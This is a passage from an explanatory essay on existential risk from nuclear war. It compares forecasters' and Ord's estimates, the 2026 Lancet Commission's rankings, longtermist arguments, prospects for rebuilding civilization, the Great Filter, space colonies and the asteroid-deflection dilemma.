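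Only 13 of the experts specialised in nuclear risk. About 42 percent of the whole expert group had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so the answers may partly reflect a general outlook. Few participants changed their minds. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, found that 10 of 161 forecasters put the risk of nuclear extinction at exactly zero, which is hard to defend for an event nobody has shown to be impossible.

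The results are now dated. Forecasters last updated their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired. The 2024 survey covered only nuclear weapons and asked about a much smaller disaster, 10 million deaths rather than about 800 million. Superforecasters in that survey gave about the same yearly chance as those in the tournament, roughly 0.05 percent. The chance of at least 10 million deaths should be higher, because it includes every larger disaster, so either superforecasters had become more optimistic or their answers to such questions are too imprecise to show the difference.

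### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the hundred years to 2120. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which people never recovered. The table shows his estimates beside the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100.

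| Danger | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | not asked separately |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | not asked separately |

Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear war, but their figures differ by a factor of 26 for AI and more than 300 for engineered pandemics. Nuclear war ranks third on Ord's list and second on the superforecasters', only because they disagree about pandemics. Its rank therefore depends as much on how dangerous people think newer technologies are as on what is known about soot.

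Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other writers cited by the institute have put similar risks from nuclear war at 0.005 percent to about 1.6 percent, a 300-fold range. Ord's estimate also covers more than extinction, so if everyone agreed on the facts, it should be higher than an estimate for extinction alone.

Ord's figure for supervolcanoes is a tenth of his figure for nuclear war, which is not a large gap for estimates this rough. The supervolcano figure is within the limits that humanity's long survival places on natural risks.

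### The Lancet Commission of 2026

In October 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a different kind of comparison, by its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health. The commission's 37 members came from health, economics, security and technology, Benton (2026) reported for Euronews in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. They measured threats in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For most threats, they calculated the difference in healthy years between the best and worst plausible futures from 2025 to 2100.

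The Commission listed 17 threats. Fifteen of them, including air pollution, smoking, climate change, naturally occurring pandemics and conventional war, could each take more than a billion healthy years that policy might save. COVID-19 took about half a billion. Obesity came first, with 23.1 billion, followed by low education and income inequality, according to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. The totals can't be added together because the same person may lose years to several causes at once.

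The Commission put two threats in a separate class at the top: nuclear war with the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Natalia Kanem, a co-chair of the Commission, said that both carried a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century. The members left out asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions because they thought both were too unlikely before 2100. They also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because nobody has made any and its dangers are too uncertain to measure.

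"Non-zero" is a weak standard, since asteroids and supervolcanoes meet it too. The Commission's list separates nuclear war from them based on a judgement about how likely each is. For that judgement, the Commission relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament, according to *Is The World Ending?*, a report from the launch by Anderson (2026). Its conclusion therefore doesn't independently confirm the tournament's. The figures it used may also already be out of date, at least for AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. The Commission plans to update its assessment every year.

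### How the ranking depends on the measure

Ord and the tournament's forecasters both rate nuclear war as less likely than AI to cause extinction. Its expected death toll, however, is far higher than that of the natural disasters that can also darken the sky. A catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, would kill at least 820 million of today's 8.2 billion people. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of causing one by 2100, which makes the expected toll at least 33 million.

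For comparison, an asteroid at least 1 km across strikes about once in 600,000 years. Even if each strike killed a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be about 140,000 deaths per century. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 to 1.1 million years. If each also killed a tenth of humanity, the expected toll would be 75,000 to 4.8 million deaths per century. That probably overstates the deaths from eruptions, given how little harm Toba seems to have done in Africa. But the upper figure is still a seventh of the one for nuclear war, so whether supervolcanoes can be ignored depends on how often they erupt.

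Nuclear war falls well below everyday causes of illness when measured by lost health. If each death takes away about 40 years of healthy life, 33 million expected deaths amount to 1.3 billion lost years. That is just above the Commission's threshold for a major threat and a small fraction of the 23.1 billion for obesity. The figure for nuclear war is a minimum, because a catastrophe could kill many more than a tenth of humanity. If the average catastrophe killed half of all people, the expected loss would be 6.6 billion years, or 13 billion using the experts' 8 percent estimate, still less than for obesity. The comparison is loose, because the figure for obesity is the difference between a good future and a bad one rather than an expected loss.

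Averaging also hides how sudden the loss would be. In the famine study's worst case, 5.3 billion people would die and the world would lose about 210 billion healthy years of life, mostly within two years of the war. The Commission expects all diseases and injuries together to take 246 billion between 2025 and 2100. Health systems can plan for obesity, which does its harm gradually, year after year. A full-scale nuclear winter might never happen, but if it did, it would overwhelm those systems.

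Extinction itself adds little to the expected loss of health. If all 8.2 billion people died, about 330 billion healthy years would be lost, so a 0.074 percent chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 0.24 billion, about half the loss from COVID-19. Smaller and likelier catastrophes account for most of the expected loss. This estimate counts only people alive now, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born.

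## What would it mean for a civilization that could settle space?

A small chance of extinction adds little to the expected harm of nuclear war if we count only people alive today. It adds a great deal if we also count people who have not been born. Sagan made that count in 1983, in reply to the argument that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million people. He assumed a level population, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 such lifetimes, so with about 5 billion people alive at a time,

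5 billion × 100,000 = 500 trillion future people

By this measure, Sagan wrote, the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for a war that killed hundreds of millions.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074 percent. If 500 trillion future lives are at stake, the expected loss is 370 billion lives, about 11,000 times the 33 million deaths implied by their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe. If this way of counting is right, the importance of a danger depends almost entirely on its chance of ending humanity.

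### How much would extinction cost?

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was "very much greater". The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, 5,000 years of civilization would take up less than half a second.

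Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret the happiness that never came about. Others, who care less about the total and more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret that the greatest achievements never happened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to space in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Like Ord, he counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe, so a nuclear winter could be one without killing everyone. The table shows how the number of possible future lives grows as the assumptions become broader. The top row is Sagan's estimate and the rest are Bostrom's, with a life counted as 100 years.

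| Assumed future | Possible lives |
|---|---|
| 5 billion people on Earth for ten million years | 5 × 10^14 |
| 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 |
| People on planets around other stars | 10^32 |
| Minds running on computers, powered by stars | 10^52 |

The third row is based on the assumption that one star in 1,000 has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. Settling space multiplies the total by 10^16, so on these assumptions nearly everyone who might ever live would live beyond Earth.

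Bostrom calculated that, even using the Earth-only figure of 10^16 lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would be worth 100 million lives. That is a hundred times the value of saving a million people for certain. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small, or even be sure that a policy would lower the risk rather than raise it. Bostrom acknowledged that philosophers have not settled how to treat extremely small chances of enormous outcomes.

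In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark argued more simply that life could flourish for billions of years, in a volume of space 10^57 times larger than the one we now use. But if the yearly chance of wiping ourselves out were 1 percent, humanity could expect to last only about a century. He gave humanity a D for its management of such risks.

One percent is a reasonable guess for the yearly chance of some kind of nuclear war, but it is far too high for the chance of extinction. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to about 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate humanity could expect to last about 100,000 years. That is still only a ten-thousandth of a billion years, so it supports a weaker form of Tegmark's point.

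### Do future people have a claim on us?

One objection is that nobody can harm a person who never exists. On this view, extinction would wrong only the people it killed.

Parfit explained why this objection is hard to answer. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change who is alive a few generations later. Suppose a risky policy causes a disaster in 300 years. Its victims would not have existed under a safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He still thought such a policy was wrong, and concluded that morality needs a principle about how many people live and how well, rather than about harm to particular people.

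But he had not found a principle that satisfied him. Simply adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The moral argument from the numbers in the table relies on the same kind of addition, so anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to distrust it. Bostrom also cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

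Another objection is that the argument is unnecessary. A war that killed 8.2 billion people would be the worst event in history even if unborn people didn't count, so preventing nuclear war would be urgent on either view. The two views differ more over how to prepare in case prevention fails. Someone who counts only living people would spend money on food for billions, while someone who counts all future generations might first stock a refuge for the few thousand people needed to continue the species.

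Some people who are unmoved by large numbers still think extinction would be a loss separate from the deaths of people now alive. Jonathan Schell's 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth* asks readers to imagine a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm. It would shorten nobody's life, yet the species would die out. This is a good test of whether present deaths are all that matters, though an imperfect one, because the last generation would also suffer, growing old with nobody to look after it.

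Bostrom lists reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on the claims of unborn people. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We may also have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Most people alive today might want humanity to continue. But these reasons don't make extinction a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

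Future generations also matter to the debate about whether countries should keep nuclear weapons to deter attack. McMahan (1986) criticised the Cold War habit of asking whether Americans would be better off "red or dead", meaning under communism or killed in a war. The question leaves out people in other countries and everyone born later.

### Could survivors rebuild industry and spaceflight?

Parfit's comparison depends on what the survivors do after a war that kills 99 percent of humanity. If they never got beyond subsistence farming, the war would cause most of the loss that extinction would.

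The optimistic case is mainly that recovery would be short compared with how long civilization could last. If 82 million survivors multiplied by 1 percent a year, they would reach 8.2 billion again in about 460 years. At 0.1 percent, which is closer to the growth rate of preindustrial farming societies, it would take about 4,600 years. Even a 10,000-year delay would use only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years Parfit had in mind. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports that Bostrom made the same point about Rome. Europe needed about a thousand years to rebuild after the Goths took the city in 410, but that is a short time for a civilization that might last millions of years.

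Bostrom therefore thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would never come. He suggests that a war might destroy a resource needed for recovery, that the human gene pool might degenerate, or that people might discover a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that small groups could bring down every new civilization. Nuclear weapons don't quite fit that description, because they need a kind of uranium or plutonium that is rare and expensive to make.

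Survivors who lost agriculture would probably get it back once the climate allowed, since people began farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age. Recovering industry is less certain, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once and we don't know how much luck it took.

The pessimistic case is mostly about fuel. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on how to rebuild civilization, notes that we have already used the most easily extracted oil. Survivors could salvage solar panels, but these lose about 1 percent of their output each year, according to *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, an article on his ideas. At that rate, a panel would produce about 60 percent of its original output after 50 years and 37 percent after a century.

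Heat is a harder problem than electricity. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but they can hardly reach the temperatures inside a blast furnace. Dartnell's essay, excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, concludes that heavy industry has to burn something, though not necessarily coal or oil. Charcoal is the obvious substitute, and Brazil still uses it to make some of its iron. Survivors would do best near fast streams for hydroelectric power and large forests to harvest. Even so, Dartnell judged that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult" (closing passage reprinted by Subrealism, 2016).

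Survivors of a nuclear war in this century would still have some coal, however, because much of it remains in the ground and a population a hundredth the size of today's would need far less. They would also need to mine less ore, because ruined cities would contain enormous amounts of already refined steel, copper and aluminium. The fuel shortage would be most serious if civilization collapsed after using up the remaining coal, or if it collapsed several times.

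Survivors would also have to keep or rediscover the knowledge. Alexander Rose, who runs the Long Now Foundation, observed that people lived among Roman aqueducts long after the society that maintained them had gone. In Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he says that such structures are worthless without that society. Survivors could learn from a library how a steam turbine works, but they would still need practice to build one. Spaceflight would be harder to recover than iron or electricity, because a rocket depends on thousands of specialised trades that only a large economy can support.

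Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Each year, a civilization uses some of its resources and faces a fixed risk of disaster. If disaster strikes or the resources run out, it collapses, lies dormant for decades, and restarts with part of its original resources.

In one future, a farming society has 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After each collapse it stays dormant for 100 years and then recovers a tenth of its original resources, 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years it is active 38 percent of the time. If it recovered half of its original resources each time, each later active period would last 120 years and the society would be active 60 percent of the time.

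Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. In most of them, the outcome depended mainly on how fast people used resources and how much they recovered after a collapse. In one high-risk future, the yearly chance of disaster mattered most. The researchers suggest preparing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and materials. They cite the Svalbard seed vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds over a million seed samples, as a real example. But the inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, and civilization always restarts in the model, so it can show what would speed up a recovery but not whether one would happen.

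### How long do civilizations last?

If nuclear war usually ends technological civilizations, it might help explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy could be sending out signals we might detect now:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and a detectable technology appears. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

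*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) puts the product of the first three terms at about 0.1 a year. It considers AI rather than nuclear war, and suggests that L would be only 100 to 200 years if civilizations destroyed themselves before they could live on more than one planet. If every habitable planet produced a civilization, the galaxy would contain 20 at any time with an L of 200 years, and 100,000 with an L of a million years. If only one habitable planet in 1,000 produced one, those numbers would fall to 0.02 and 100. The galaxy could look empty because civilizations are short-lived or because life or intelligence rarely arises.

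*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) treats L, the length of time a civilization remains detectable, separately from the other six terms and names nuclear war among the threats to a civilization's survival. It argues that researchers can estimate the other terms from star formation and statistical reasoning. L is harder to estimate because we know of only one technological civilization, and it hasn't ended.

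The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *The Great Filter* (1998) that the equation also assumes a civilization never returns once it disappears. Blanco and colleagues replace L with the total time for which a civilization is active. The farming society in their simulation would count as active for 380 years out of 1,000. Two such societies would both be active only about 14 percent of the time (0.38 × 0.38), so even a galaxy with many civilizations might seem quiet.

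### Could nuclear war be the Great Filter?

Hanson asked why nobody seems to have settled the stars. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilization that expands across the universe, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and animals that use tools. Humanity is at the eighth. None of the billion trillion stars whose history we could have seen seems to have produced a civilization that reached the ninth. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called the whole set of obstacles the Great Filter.

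If the improbable step was an early one, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it is still to come, something stops nearly every civilization like ours. Hanson therefore thought that finding life that began independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest the early steps are easy.

Nuclear war could stop a civilization before it settles space, because it may learn to build nuclear weapons long before it can live on other planets. Sagan and the astronomer William Newman proposed that civilizations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose the territorial aggression that would make them spread. Hanson replied that this would have to happen very reliably, and that Sagan and Newman gave no reason to expect that it would.

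A filter has to be very reliable to stop every civilization. Suppose 1,000 civilizations had reached our stage and each had a 99 percent chance of destroying itself before it spread. About ten would still have spread. For an even chance that none had, each would have needed a 99.93 percent chance of destroying itself. Hanson thought it possible but unlikely that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids devastation. Even that would leave most of the filter unexplained, because a millionth of a billion trillion stars is still a million billion.

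A nuclear war that leaves survivors is a weak filter because they can rebuild and try again. Suppose that each time a civilization reaches our stage, it has a 10 percent chance of spreading into space, a 10 percent chance of extinction, and an 80 percent chance of collapsing and later returning to the same stage. Spreading and extinction are equally likely, so half of all such civilizations would eventually spread. For nuclear war to explain why we see no other civilizations, it would nearly always have to cause extinction or permanent collapse. Studies of refuges suggest that even a full-scale war on Earth would probably leave survivors, although a war on another planet could be deadlier if its arsenals were larger or its oceans smaller.

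The idea also assumes that other intelligent species would behave like us. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) calls nuclear self-destruction a "very anthropogenic assumption" and suggests another candidate, a fall in birth rates that gradually empties a planet, though it acknowledges that this assumption is just as human-centred. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. But because some of it might be ahead of us, he saw the silence as a reason to take dangers such as nuclear war more seriously. That is a fair reason for caution, but the silence doesn't show which danger to fear.

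### Would settling space protect people?

A nuclear winter on Earth would not affect the climate of another planet. Bostrom argues that once humanity has many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster confined to one planet could kill everyone. But the colonies would have to survive without supplies from Earth. If Earth's industry collapsed, a base on Mars that imported medicines, computer chips and spare parts would last only until its stores ran out. People in New Zealand could fall back on simpler farming if imports stopped, but colonists on Mars could not, because they would need machines to breathe.

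Mars would also be much harsher than Earth during a nuclear winter. It gets about 43 percent as much sunlight as Earth normally does, close to the 40 percent of normal sunlight that would reach Earth's surface in the second year after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. Its average temperature is about −60°C, and its air is far too thin to breathe. People who could grow food on Mars could do it more cheaply in greenhouses on Earth, where air and water would be available outside.

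Hanson suggested that fear of the Great Filter might justify projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where, in the early 1990s, eight people tried to live for two years on what they grew inside. The oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. A colony in space would have to solve this problem, but a shelter from nuclear winter could take in outside air.

A space colony would have advantages against other dangers. Months of travel would act as a quarantine against contagious disease, and the colony would be out of reach of hungry refugees and most weapons. It could also outlast an asteroid impact large enough to make shelters on Earth useless. But a colony would not help the billions of people still on Earth.

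Independent colonies are also a long way off, and they would protect nobody until they existed. If the risk of extinction from nuclear war is about 1 in 100,000 a year, establishing an independent colony a century sooner would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. That is a small gain for an enormous project if nuclear war is the only threat considered, unless the true risk is much higher. Someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers would consider even that gain worth almost any effort, but reducing the risk of war would protect the same future and also the people alive now.

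### The deflection dilemma

People who can travel around the solar system can also move asteroids. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that any method of defending Earth by deflecting asteroids could also be used to push a harmless one towards it.

At the time, the method experts discussed most was setting off several nuclear explosions near an asteroid. Each would have to be gentle, since a sudden change in velocity of more than about 1 metre per second could break the asteroid apart. Sagan, Ostro (an asteroid researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) and their colleagues calculated that about 60 megatons in total could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. That is about a seventh of the explosive power in the best-known calculation for a full-scale nuclear war. An asteroid 1.5 km across would release about 100,000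 megatons on impact, and they thought it would probably kill more than a billion people.

Searching for dangerous asteroids would also reveal more potential weapons. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least 1 km across, enough to give an attacker a suitable one about once a century. Sagan and Ostro expected about 2,000 in all. If astronomers found nearly all of them, a suitable one would come along about every five years.

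Sagan and Ostro still supported the search, because it was cheap and would show whether there was a real threat. They wanted governments to wait before developing ways to move asteroids, because the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilization was only one in a few thousand per century and astronomers would probably have decades of warning. They could not estimate the chance that someone would misuse the technology, but thought this was probably much higher. The plan was weaker against comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was unaffordable anyway.

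In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit without explosives. The European Space Agency planned a follow-up mission, Hera, to examine the result, according to Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*. The dilemma remains even without nuclear explosives, because Sagan and Ostro's argument applies to any method that can move an asteroid far enough.

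Others consider the danger small, including Founders Pledge in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. A government at war would have little use for a weapon that took years to arrive, that foreign telescopes could track, and that would ruin its own harvests. Sagan and Ostro worried more about leaders who did not care about their own people, citing Hitler's order to destroy Germany in 1945. Such a leader would need to hide the plan for years, although Sagan and Ostro thought an attacker might set off the explosions behind the asteroid, out of sight of Earth.

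Settling space could give many more people the ability to aim an asteroid at the Earth. Engineers have already proposed moving asteroids into Earth orbit to mine them for platinum and similar metals, and the ability would spread if this became an ordinary industry. By then, though, an impact might no longer kill everyone, because some people would live elsewhere.
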